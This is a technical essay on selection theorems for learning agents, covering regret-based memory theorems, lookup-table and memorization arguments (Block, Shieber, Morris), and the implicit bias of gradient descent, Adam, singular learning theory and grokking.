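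Bets at several thresholds solve this problem. In each bet, the agent chooses between receiving a prize if the test succeeds and receiving the same prize if it wins a lottery with a known chance. With ten lotteries, at chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a perfect agent prefers the 60% machine to six of them and the 90% machine to nine. For K evenly spaced thresholds, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). If the predictions for all other tests are linear functions of the predictions for a finite set, the same bets reveal how the agent's predictions should change after each action and observation.

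The error bound is weak unless the average regret is very small. With ten thresholds and an average regret of 2%, it allows a typical (root mean square) error of 0.21. Reducing this to 0.07 requires an average regret of about 0.1%. As in the Kelly example, the average loss grows with the square of the error. An agent that mistakes a 60% chance for 70% chooses wrongly at only one of the ten lotteries, the one with a 65% chance, and loses 5 percentage points there.

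No number of thresholds would recover counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and a light comes on half the time whichever one the agent presses. A hidden coin toss might decide whether the light comes on regardless of the button, or it might decide which button works on that occasion. If the agent presses the left button and the light comes on, the right button would also have worked in the first case but not in the second. Every action has the same probabilities in both cases, so an agent can predict and plan perfectly without knowing which case it is in. Nayebi concludes that recovering counterfactuals requires further assumptions about the hidden causes.

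### What a memory has to keep apart

Suppose a robot stands in front of a door. In one history it heard a lock click, and the door has a 25% chance of opening. In another it heard nothing, and the chance is 75%. The robot now sees the same thing in both cases. If it doesn't remember whether there was a click, it must bet the same way after both histories, or randomise in the same way. Its probabilities of picking the wrong side after the two histories therefore add up to 1, so they average ½. With a margin of 0.25, picking the wrong side gives a regret of 2/3, so the robot's average regret on these bets is ½ × 2/3, or one third.

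Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this example. An evaluator repeatedly draws a test and a pair of histories that end in the same observation. Let q be the share of draws in which the agent's memory merges the two histories although the test requires opposite bets with a margin of at least γ. The agent's average regret is then at least qc/2. If γ is 0.25, c is 2/3, so an agent that merges such histories in 30% of draws has an average regret of at least 0.30 × 2/3 ÷ 2 = 0.10. At the same γ, an agent with an average regret of 2% can merge such histories in at most 6% of draws.

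The 30% is a share of combinations of histories and tests. If the robot's memory merged 30% of the pairs but only one test in ten involved the door, q would be 3% and the guaranteed regret would be only 0.01. As Nayebi acknowledges, no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

Like Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem, the memory theorem does not really constrain a network that can reread its whole history, because the network's "memory" can be the history itself.

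An agent can store a distinction without storing it in a form that an observer can read, and without storing enough to reconstruct the environment. A robot could record the click in a scrambled code and still satisfy the memory theorem. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves two separate theorems about agents that must cope with several environments without being told which one they are in. One shows that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between them. The other shows that the memory also determines the local transition probabilities, but it requires the much stronger assumption that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would do on a rich set of additional goals.

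Yamin and colleagues also trained small networks in a maze with a corridor leading to a fork. The agent had to reach the upper or lower end, but in half of the episodes its up and down controls were swapped. Networks without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, and those with some form of memory 75% to 88%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the agent's first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, because the agent had not yet tried those controls. On later visits, it was correct 97% to 100% of the time for networks with memory and 50% for those without.

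This is direct evidence that gradient descent can produce the distinction a memory theorem predicts, though only in a maze designed to require it. It isn't strictly a test of Yamin and colleagues' theorem, which assumes the agent does nearly as well as one that knows from the start how the controls work. No agent in this maze can meet that standard, since each must guess on its first visit to the fork. Predicting the agent's next position from its memory was harder than detecting the swap. For the two recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next, predictions at the fork were wrong 17% and 28% of the time, compared with 46% and 48% for always guessing the most common result. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, again because of the first visit.

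### Whether the tasks test the distinction

Much of what an agent doesn't know about its environment makes no difference to its decisions. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, prove that knowing the hidden state would not improve an agent's performance exactly when one action is best in every state that its history leaves possible. They also show that the best decision may require little information. Suppose an agent must choose between two throws to land a ball near a target on a flat field, and the penalty is the squared distance from the target. Three numbers are enough to choose the better throw for any target, however complicated the hidden physics. Two are the coordinates of the difference between the throws' average landing points, and the third is the difference between their average squared distances from a fixed origin.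 An agent with these numbers could choose optimally and know almost nothing else about the ball.

Nayebi derives a corollary about environments that switch between hidden regimes, such as normal and swapped controls. If the same test calls for opposite confident bets in two regimes, an agent with low regret must usually distinguish them. Nayebi suggests that competence across a mixture of regimes favours persistent internal variables, and compares these to emotions in animals, but makes no claim about subjective experience. The comparison goes well beyond the proof, which only requires the agent to have the information when it bets. The agent could work out the regime each time from a stored record, and it doesn't need a single variable that influences all its behaviour.

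### When two agents must store the same thing

Another of Nayebi's corollaries shows that if two agents' average regret on the same tests approaches zero, their memories match up to a relabelling, given two further assumptions. The first is that each memory is minimal, meaning that it merges any two histories that agree on all the confident bets. The second is that whenever two histories differ in their confident bets, the evaluation includes a test on which they require opposite bets.

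The conclusion that agents' memories must agree depends mostly on the assumption that those memories are minimal. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) shows why for a finite set of tasks with definite answers. Any memory that is good enough for all the tasks must distinguish between inputs for which some task has different answers, but it may make further distinctions. For example, one robot might also remember the date, and another the colour of the walls. Only memories with no extra distinctions must be the same up to a relabelling. An agent can have low regret without discarding the extra distinctions, so if trained networks have minimal memories, something else about their architecture or training must explain it.

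The corollary's assumptions also conflict when probabilities are moderate. With a cutoff of γ = 0.25, neither a 40% nor a 60% chance of rain is a confident bet, so minimality requires merging two histories that differ only in which of these chances they imply. But an agent that merges them must bet wrongly after one of them, so its regret can't approach zero if the evaluation includes bets on rain. The corollary therefore applies mainly where nearly every question has a confident answer. Minimality also requires merging a 76% chance with a 99% chance, which loses the information that threshold bets are supposed to recover.

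Real networks also train on slightly different data, so a useful theorem about convergence has to hold when their behaviour differs slightly. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines this for abstract world models that take in actions, update a hidden state and produce observations. If their structure is unrestricted, two models can behave identically and have no common simplest form, even approximately. Minimal models whose states combine linearly do have a common form, and it survives small differences in behaviour. Under a mild further condition, the same is true of minimal models in which the current state, action and observation determine the next state. Cifuentes suspects that neural networks favour the linear kind, but no experiment has yet tested this.

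An agreement "up to a relabelling" may also be hard to detect, because the translation between two memories can be arbitrarily complicated. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a more specific match under stronger assumptions. If a linear map (plus a constant shift) translates between two networks at two adjacent layers, then individual units in the earlier layer must also match, provided the task makes real use of them. The guaranteed share of matching units is the minimum number of units the task requires, divided by the width of the layer. If a task needs 80 units, the theorem guarantees that 80% of them match in a layer of 100 but only 8% in a layer of 1,000. The guarantee is weakest for networks with a lot of spare capacity. Researchers have measured growing similarity between large networks, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes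 that the result depends heavily on the metric.

### From modular information to a modular mechanism

Nayebi's remaining corollary applies the memory theorem to each block of tests when the tests fall into separate blocks, such as questions about the weather and questions about doors. It implies that an agent with low overall regret must keep most of the distinctions that each block tests, though the bound is weaker for rarer blocks. If the overall regret is 2% and the margin is 0.25, the memory can merge histories that it should keep apart in at most 12% of draws for a block that makes up half of the tests, and at most 60% for a block that makes up a tenth.

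Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but it doesn't require the agent to have modules. Suppose the robot must remember whether it is raining and whether the door is locked. It could store each fact in its own unit, or store a single number from 0 to 3 for the combination. Both memories contain the same information and lead to the same bets. The corollary also doesn't require the blocks to depend on different facts. If both sets of questions depend on whether it is raining, the robot can use one stored fact to answer both.

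A modular mechanism would have separate parts for the weather and the doors, so disabling the weather part would leave the robot's bets about doors intact. Damage to the single number would usually affect bets about both. The difference can be seen only by intervening inside the network.

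## What behaviour cannot settle: lookup tables and memorization

The robot that stores one number for the weather and the door places exactly the same bets as the robot that stores two separate facts. A more extreme possibility is a robot that works nothing out and instead looks up its action in a list of every situation it could meet. Any behaviour that covers a finite number of situations could come from such a lookup table. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with several mechanisms, which philosophers call underdetermination, and a theorem that assumes only that a system behaves well can't establish which mechanism the system uses.

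### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known version of this argument in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argued against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. Two people taking turns at a keyboard for an hour can produce only a finite number of different conversations. Block imagined a team of programmers who list all the conversations in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new sentence, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

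This machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it is only as intelligent as a toaster, because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The argument also applies beyond conversation. If a robot's senses register only finitely many signals, programmers could in principle list every sequence of signals it might receive in a given time and choose a response to each. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) traces the basic idea to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy about a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses.

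Philosophers still dispute what the example implies about intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Selection theorems don't depend on the answer. The problem for them is only that two systems can behave identically and work differently, and Block's machine is a clear case. Block also thinks Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, so ruling out lookup tables would still leave many possible mechanisms for intelligent behaviour.

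### A table can satisfy the recovery theorems

The 2025 theorem on world models applies to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its architecture, including a lookup table. In the sticky-door example, the observer's questions differ only in k, the number of successes that separates the two options. The robot can answer them from a 25-row table, with "wait" for k = 0 to 6 and "push" for k = 7 to 24. The observer will arrive at the same estimate as before, 0.28, but the robot doesn't store that number or use it to decide anything.

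Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They say the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or any other particular purpose. They aim to show that the agent has learned how the environment really behaves, and don't claim to recover whatever model it uses to choose its actions. A table fits this description, because somebody or something had to know about the door to fill in the rows correctly. The theorem therefore constrains what information training must put into an agent, but it places little constraint on how the agent uses that information when it acts.

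Richens and colleagues also infer that a capable network's internal activity must encode a world model, since the network's actions depend on that activity. The table robot's activity encodes one only across many decisions. For any one decision, the robot reads a single row, which contains "wait" or "push" and gives almost no information about the probability. A researcher who recorded the robot's activity during that decision wouldn't find a world model.

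An agent can even plan without storing a model of the world. Suppose it starts with a rough plan, guesses from its evidence how the world works, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit that guess. It then discards the guess and makes another. After enough rounds, it can arrive at the same plan as an agent that first builds a careful model and then searches for the best plan. Its memory would not contain an overall view of the world, although an observer could recover one from its choices.

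A researcher can test whether an agent uses a model by changing something inside it. If a robot plans using a stored probability of 0.28 and someone changes this to 0.60, the robot will switch at k = 15 instead of k = 7. Eight of its answers change together, all as the new probability requires, whereas changing one row of the lookup table changes only one answer.

Interpretability researchers run experiments of this kind on networks. They look for internal activity that represents, for example, the position on a game board, alter that activity, and check whether the network then acts as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this method risks circular reasoning. Assuming that an agent responds sensibly to such changes means assuming that it copes well with interventions, and Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that copes well with enough interventions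 already has a causal model. The warning is fair if researchers take the sensible response for granted, but it seems less serious if they measure the response, because the experiment can then fail, as it would for the lookup table.

### The agent-like structure problem

Wentworth's agent-like structure problem asks when a system that acts like an agent must also be built like one. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes that agent structure consists of three parts: a world model that updates on observations, a planning module that uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of the agent's values that ranks those results. The post describes the kind of theorem its research team hoped to find, which would specify the least agent structure a network could have, given its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it performed.

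The post names lookup tables as an obvious obstacle, since any policy that performs well could be rewritten as a table with no such structure. It suggests two ways to exclude them. One is to limit the length of the program that implements the policy, because a table needs a row for every sequence of observations and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. The other is to require that the policy keep performing well in larger and larger classes of environments, because any fixed table will eventually lack the rows it needs.

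Limiting the program's length adds a premise about the inside of the system. Block anticipated this reply and pointed out that it concedes that behaviour alone is not enough. The concession defeats his opponents' position, because they wanted to define intelligence by behaviour. Engineers can easily accept it, since they know exactly how large their networks are.

### How large a table would have to be

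Block considers the objection that his machine is too big to exist. On a rough estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences could go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument needs the machine only to be logically possible. He also suggests that a machine with a modest table and a few tricks for changing the subject might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things.

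Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible but thinks physical possibility matters more. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculates how long a conversation a table could support if it filled the whole universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, an extremely small unit of space. He assumes that speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. The table could cover 37 seconds of conversation, or about 27 if signals need time to travel from where the answer is stored. A universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds. With more realistic storage of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile could cover less than 6 seconds.

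For smaller tables, a counting argument gives the minimum size. Suppose a table stores every input and every output as a separate entry. It may abbreviate the entries, using shorter codes for those that occur more often, but it must be able to tell where each code ends. Information theory limits how short such codes can be: if code i has length lᵢ, the sum of 2^(−lᵢ) over all the codes can't exceed 1. If the table has m entries in total and entry i appears nᵢ times, the smallest possible size is

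Σ nᵢ log₂(m / nᵢ) bits.

When all m entries are different, this is m log₂ m bits. Four different entries, for example, need codes of 2 bits each, or 8 bits in total. The program that searches the table and translates the codes takes additional space.

Suppose a program one million bits long appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any input. A lookup table of that length can hold about 63,000 different entries, or 31,500 pairs of inputs and outputs. If the program gives correct answers to more than about 31,500 different inputs, chosen so that no entry repeats, it can't be such a table. A program that actually adds the zeros stays the same length however many inputs it receives.

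This bound assumes that the table stores its inputs, but some tables don't need to. A table of yes-or-no answers for every number from one to a million can list the answers in order, which takes a million bits. The formula would give about 23 million bits if the answers were evenly split. Tables can also use a short calculation on the input to locate the answer. A safer bound counts only the space that the answers need, which is at least one bit each for unrelated yes-or-no answers.

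Even if a valid bound shows that a program is too small to be a table, the program may compute a different function that agrees with the intended one on every input tested, or it may compute the intended function in an unexpected way. Block describes a computer that reproduces a person's side of a conversation by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. Its storage wouldn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, but its mechanism would be nothing like the person's own thinking.

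### When the environment outgrows the table

A theorem about finite automata uses the second way of excluding tables. It considers an environment that grows in stages, where each stage contains the earlier ones and may add new states and goals. A policy's score at each stage is the sum of its probabilities of success over every combination of starting state and goal. A table has a finite number of rows and a default action for everything else. If its rows cover 1,000 combinations, it behaves on all the others like a constant policy that always takes the default action. Its score therefore can't exceed that constant policy's by more than 1,000, however large the environment becomes. So a policy whose score grows faster than every constant policy's is not a table.

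The theorem's conclusion about what such a policy must contain assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads its history and goal one symbol at a time, moves to a new state or stays put after each symbol, and acts according to its final state. If the policy is not a table with a default action, at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. Some of those inputs have more symbols than the automaton has states, so it must revisit a state while reading them, completing a cycle.

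According to the theorem, the automaton has at least two distinct cycles, one for each action. This is slightly too strong if the cycles have to be separate loops. A two-state automaton could alternate between its states, pushing after an even number of symbols and waiting after an odd number. It would have only one loop, but could stop at either of two points on it.

The theorem compares growth rates, so it excludes some cases it ought to cover. Suppose each stage adds 100 doors, 50 that the robot must push and 50 that it must pull. A perfect robot gains 100 points per stage, and one that always pushes gains 50. Both scores grow in proportion to the number of doors, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to the perfect robot. But its proof still applies, because the perfect robot's lead grows by 50 points per stage and eventually exceeds the number of rows in any table.

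No finite experiment can show that a policy's lead will keep growing forever. A table with a million rows could handle the first 10,000 stages perfectly. Robustness is therefore useful evidence only when combined with a limit on size, which determines how many stages a table could handle.

The structure that the theorem guarantees is also very simple. A robot that pushes if the last symbol it read was a 1, and waits otherwise, has the required cycles. The cycles show that the robot treats infinitely many inputs alike because of something they have in common, which a lookup table never does. But the robot needn't have a world model, a planner or anything resembling values. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives an example that passes both filters. A robot that always keeps to the left-hand wall will get through any maze without loops. Its program is tiny and works however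 large the maze is, but it contains no representation of where the robot is going.

### How much a trained network can memorize

Networks trained by gradient descent can memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much by training language models on random sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text these models read and write. Each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 11 bits of information and each sequence carried 704. No pattern could help the models predict the next token, so any better-than-chance prediction on the training sequences had to come from storing them.

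Every model with enough capacity memorized small sets of sequences completely. As the sets grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network of 100 million parameters could memorize about 510,000 of these sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 increased the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other training setups give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method and estimated about 0.78 bits per parameter for its small networks. Both figures reflect what training achieved, and a better training method might store more, so Morris and colleagues describe theirs as a lower bound on capacity.

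This matters when we apply the table bound to a real network. Suppose the network has 100 million 16-bit parameters and all the inputs and outputs are different.

| Assumed storage per parameter | Total storage | Largest table of distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits, as measured | 360 million bits | about 7.5 million |
| 16 bits, the full size of the parameters | 1.6 billion bits | about 31 million |

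Only the figure of 31 million is a true bound. Morris and colleagues prove that a model can't memorize more information than its parameters contain, and 100 million parameters of 16 bits contain at most 1.6 billion bits. A network that answers more than about 31 million different questions correctly therefore can't be a table that stores every question and answer. The figure of 7.5 million is a reasonable guess at the most that a network trained by gradient descent could store, but a network that passed it might be better at memorizing than the ones in the experiment. For a table that stores only unrelated yes-or-no answers, the true bound is 1.6 billion answers.

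Shieber shows that a random sample can establish how much of a large set of questions a system can answer. If a system could answer fewer than half of them, its chance of getting at least three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen questions right would be less than 1 in 10²⁷. For example, there are a trillion ways to choose two numbers below a million to add together. A network that passes this test on randomly chosen sums can almost certainly answer at least 500 billion of them. Even at one bit per answer, a table of those answers would be over 300 times too large for the network. The sample has to come from the whole set of sums, because a network tested only on sums that are common in its training data might have memorized them.

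A similar comparison applies to language models and their training data. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 32 bits per parameter, it has about one sixtieth of a bit for each training token, so it can't have stored all its training text word for word. It could still have memorized a small part of it.

It is hard to tell from a model's output which part that is. Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, with duplicates removed, and tested how often the models could complete a passage exactly. When the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it about as often as passages they had never seen. Their exact completions of training text therefore came from general patterns. In these experiments, models began to generalize once the data exceeded their capacity, which Morris and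 colleagues link to "grokking".

### Programs that are partly tables

Most practical programs combine calculation with looking things up. To find the square of a number's last digit, a program can divide by 10, keep the remainder and look up its square in a table with ten rows. This works for whole numbers of any length, so the program passes every test of size and robustness even though half of its method is a table lookup. Another program might have a way to check a proposed answer but no way to find one directly, so it tries every possibility until one passes the check. Whether this counts as calculating the answer depends partly on how we define calculation.

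The network that adds numbers could be a similar hybrid. Schoolchildren learn to add numbers of any length by memorizing the 100 sums of two single digits and learning a rule for carrying. A network might learn one carrying rule for all six positions, or a separate version for each. Both networks would give the same answers for all trillion sums, and both are far too small to be complete tables. But only the first would still give correct answers for numbers with seven digits.

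## Which of many equally good solutions gradient descent reaches

No theorem about performance on those trillion sums can establish whether training will produce the network with one carrying rule or the one with a separate rule for each position. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A selection theorem narrows the set of possible systems, and inductive bias determines which of them training produces. If the bias favours the structure a theorem describes, networks may acquire that structure even where the theorem's assumptions fail.

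### Two parameters and one training example

Consider a model that multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. Its only training example pairs the input (1, 2) with the desired output 5, and the loss is the squared error. Every pair of parameters on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example perfectly, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 2.5).

Gradient descent from (0, 0) always ends at (1, 2). w₂ multiplies an input twice as large as w₁ does, so the loss is twice as steep in w₂ and each step changes w₂ by twice as much. Sign-based descent uses only the sign of each slope and moves both parameters by the same amount, so from the same start it ends at about (1.67, 1.67). Gradient descent can reach (5, 0), but only from certain starting points, such as (4, −2).

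The solutions (1, 2), (1.67, 1.67) and (5, 0) all have zero loss, yet for the new input (1, 0) they give 1, 1.67 and 5. A theorem that assumes perfect performance on the training example can establish only that w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent from the origin converges in problems of this kind to the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, √(w₁² + w₂²). Here that fit is (1, 2), whose norm is 2.24, compared with 2.36 for (1.67, 1.67) and 5 for (5, 0).

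A small norm is different from the kind of simplicity that selection theorems require. The solution (0, 2.5) doesn't use the first input, but gradient descent started at zero reaches (1, 2), which uses both. Nayebi's corollary about agents with matching memories assumes that neither memory makes unnecessary distinctions, and a bias towards small parameters doesn't guarantee this.

### The widest margin

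Soudry and colleagues' main result concerns classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary. With the usual loss functions, a classifier that gets every training example right can always lower its loss by enlarging its parameters. The parameters therefore grow without limit during training, and only their direction affects the classification. Soudry and colleagues prove that, from any starting point, this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens even though the loss function has no term that rewards a wide margin, because the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient.

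Convergence to the limiting direction is very slow. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance from that direction is proportional to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves the distance. This helps explain why further training can improve a classifier that no longer makes training errors. It also means that training may stop long before the classifier gets close to the solution in the theorem.

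The result is specific to gradient descent. If the only training example is (1, 2), gradient descent tends towards the direction (1, 2) and sign-based descent towards (1, 1), and these two classifiers put the new input (3, −2) in opposite classes. Adam, the most widely used optimiser in deep learning, can behave like either. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) explains that Adam reaches the same boundary as gradient descent if its formula includes a small fixed number called the stability constant, and a boundary like sign-based descent's if that constant is zero. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam behaves like gradient descent when it processes one example at a time but not when it processes all of them at once.

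These proofs are for linear models. For a class of deeper networks, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Lyu and Li proved a weaker result, that any limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. A direction can satisfy those conditions without maximizing the margin. Even an exact result about margins would describe only where the boundary lies, and different mechanisms could produce the same boundary.

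### Random networks that fit the data

Much of the bias might come from the architecture rather than from gradient descent. Suppose a network has ten parameters that are each on or off. If one function requires three of them to have particular values, 128 of the 1,024 possible settings compute it. If another requires nine, only two settings do. Random choice would produce the simpler function 64 times as often.

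In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds each function about as often as random sampling of parameters that fit the training data would. In each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks to zero training error and counted how often each function appeared. These frequencies closely matched the estimated probabilities under random sampling for several architectures and optimisers. The probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude and strongly favoured simple functions with few test errors. The researchers concluded that the architecture is the main source of this bias.

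Their estimates rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also define a function as a list of answers to a set of test questions, so the experiment gives no evidence about which mechanism gradient descent favours among those that give the same answers.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided the approximation by drawing random parameters until a network classified every training image correctly. With over 10,000 parameters and only 2 to 32 training images, a network could easily have fit the training set and still gotten every other image wrong. Yet the randomly drawn networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. However, the comparison was between networks with similar losses, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent would have done much better without this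 restriction.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from unusually large parameters, so training practically stopped as soon as the errors disappeared. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With the original starting parameters, trained networks classified 83.6% of new images correctly and guessed networks 82.8%. With standard starting parameters, trained networks reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessed networks hardly changed.

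*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) extended the comparison to 600 training images, using a sampling technique from physics because guessing would have taken too long. The table compares the accuracy on new images of a typical random network that fits the training set with that of a network of the same architecture trained by gradient descent.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: trained | Clothing: random | Clothing: trained |
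|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as data grows, which would reconcile the earlier findings. The advantage does shrink in percentage points, but on digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The trend towards equality is therefore less clear than it looks in percentage points. The networks were also small, and their parameters could only be +1 or −1.

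Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study simplified networks that reconstruct a matrix from partial measurements. They prove that guessing weights works less well as the networks get wider, until the training data don't help. For one kind of network, they also prove that guessing approaches perfect generalization as depth increases. Gradient descent did well in all their experiments.

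Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove something close to a selection theorem for random networks. Suppose a network of width w and depth d could explain the data, and a network is picked at random from all those of larger width W and depth D that fit n training examples. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its error rate on new inputs is at most wdWD/n. If w is 10, d is 3, W is 1,000 and D is 10, the bound is informative only above roughly 300,000 examples, which is still far fewer than the large network's 9 million or so parameters. So if a short rule explains the data, most large networks that fit enough of it will also follow the rule on new inputs of the same kind. Networks that memorize the training set and guess elsewhere would be rare. The theorem doesn't determine how the typical network computes its answers.

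### How much room a solution has

Training stops at a low loss rather than at exactly zero, so the near-solutions around a solution also matter. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how many there are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines V(ε) as the volume of parameters near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, this volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and a solution with a low λ has many near-solutions around it.

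In the two-parameter example, the near-solutions form a strip along the line with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If a second training example fixed both parameters, the near-solutions would form an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the strip's width by a factor of 10 and the ellipse's area by a factor of 100.

The theory mainly concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each setting of the parameters given the data. If two solutions fit n examples equally well and their coefficients λ differ by 5, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lower λ by a factor of around n⁵, or 10²⁰ for 10,000 examples. *Patterning* (2026) accordingly treats λ as determining which of two algorithms with equal loss is more probable.

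Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, though. In the two-parameter example, the strip is equally wide everywhere, so volume favours no point on the line, but gradient descent from zero always ends at (1, 2). According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little reason in advance to expect methods like gradient descent to prefer the solutions with the lowest λ. In *Almost Bayesian*, however, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that, with reasonable settings, gradient descent with noisy steps eventually settles into a modified version of the Bayesian distribution, limited to the parameters it can reach, and they report supporting experiments. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also found less volume around networks deliberately trained to generalize badly than around ordinary ones. But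 *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the connection to gradient descent as a central open question. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning agents, but calls the link to gradient-based training conjectural.

### Grokking

Grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022, is the clearest case of equal training performance with different mechanisms. They trained small networks on tasks such as clock arithmetic, where 100 + 20 = 7 on a clock with 113 hours. The networks soon answered all the training questions correctly but failed on new ones, which they began to answer correctly only much later in training. They had first memorized the answers and then learned an algorithm, which other researchers have since reverse-engineered.

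In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalizes large parameters. The rest of the loss falls as the network becomes more confident in correct answers, which takes larger parameters. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism efficient if it produces confident answers with a small parameter norm. If an algorithm is more efficient than memorization but slower to learn, the network will memorize first. It can then lower its loss further by strengthening the algorithm and weakening the memorized answers.

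Memorization needs more norm for every extra example, whereas the algorithm already covers new examples. Suppose the algorithm costs 100 units of norm and memorization costs one unit per 20 examples. Memorization is then cheaper below 2,000 examples and the algorithm is cheaper above. From the existence of such a critical size, Varma and colleagues derived several predictions, which they tested on clock arithmetic:

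- The norm needed for a given confidence rose with the size of the dataset in networks that could only memorize, because their training answers were random. In networks that used the algorithm, it stayed the same.
- When networks that had grokked continued training on a small enough part of their data, their accuracy on new questions fell from 100% to almost zero. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". As predicted, the fall was sharp and occurred at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay.
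- Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy, apparently because they mixed both mechanisms. The theory allowed for this outcome but did not require it.

Ungrokking is especially relevant to selection theorems because a network can lose a general algorithm that still answers every question in the smaller dataset correctly. The network loses it because memorizing has become a more efficient way to fit the data.

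Grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, so this explanation is incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that gradient descent's own bias has a similar effect. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) shows that rounding errors cause some failures to grok without weight decay. As the network grows more confident, the computed gradient becomes exactly zero for many examples, and grokking stops partway. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) finds that networks kept their algorithm when researchers turned off weight decay after grokking, and concludes that weight decay doesn't drive generalization. That goes too far, because a network may need weight decay to find an algorithm but not to keep it.

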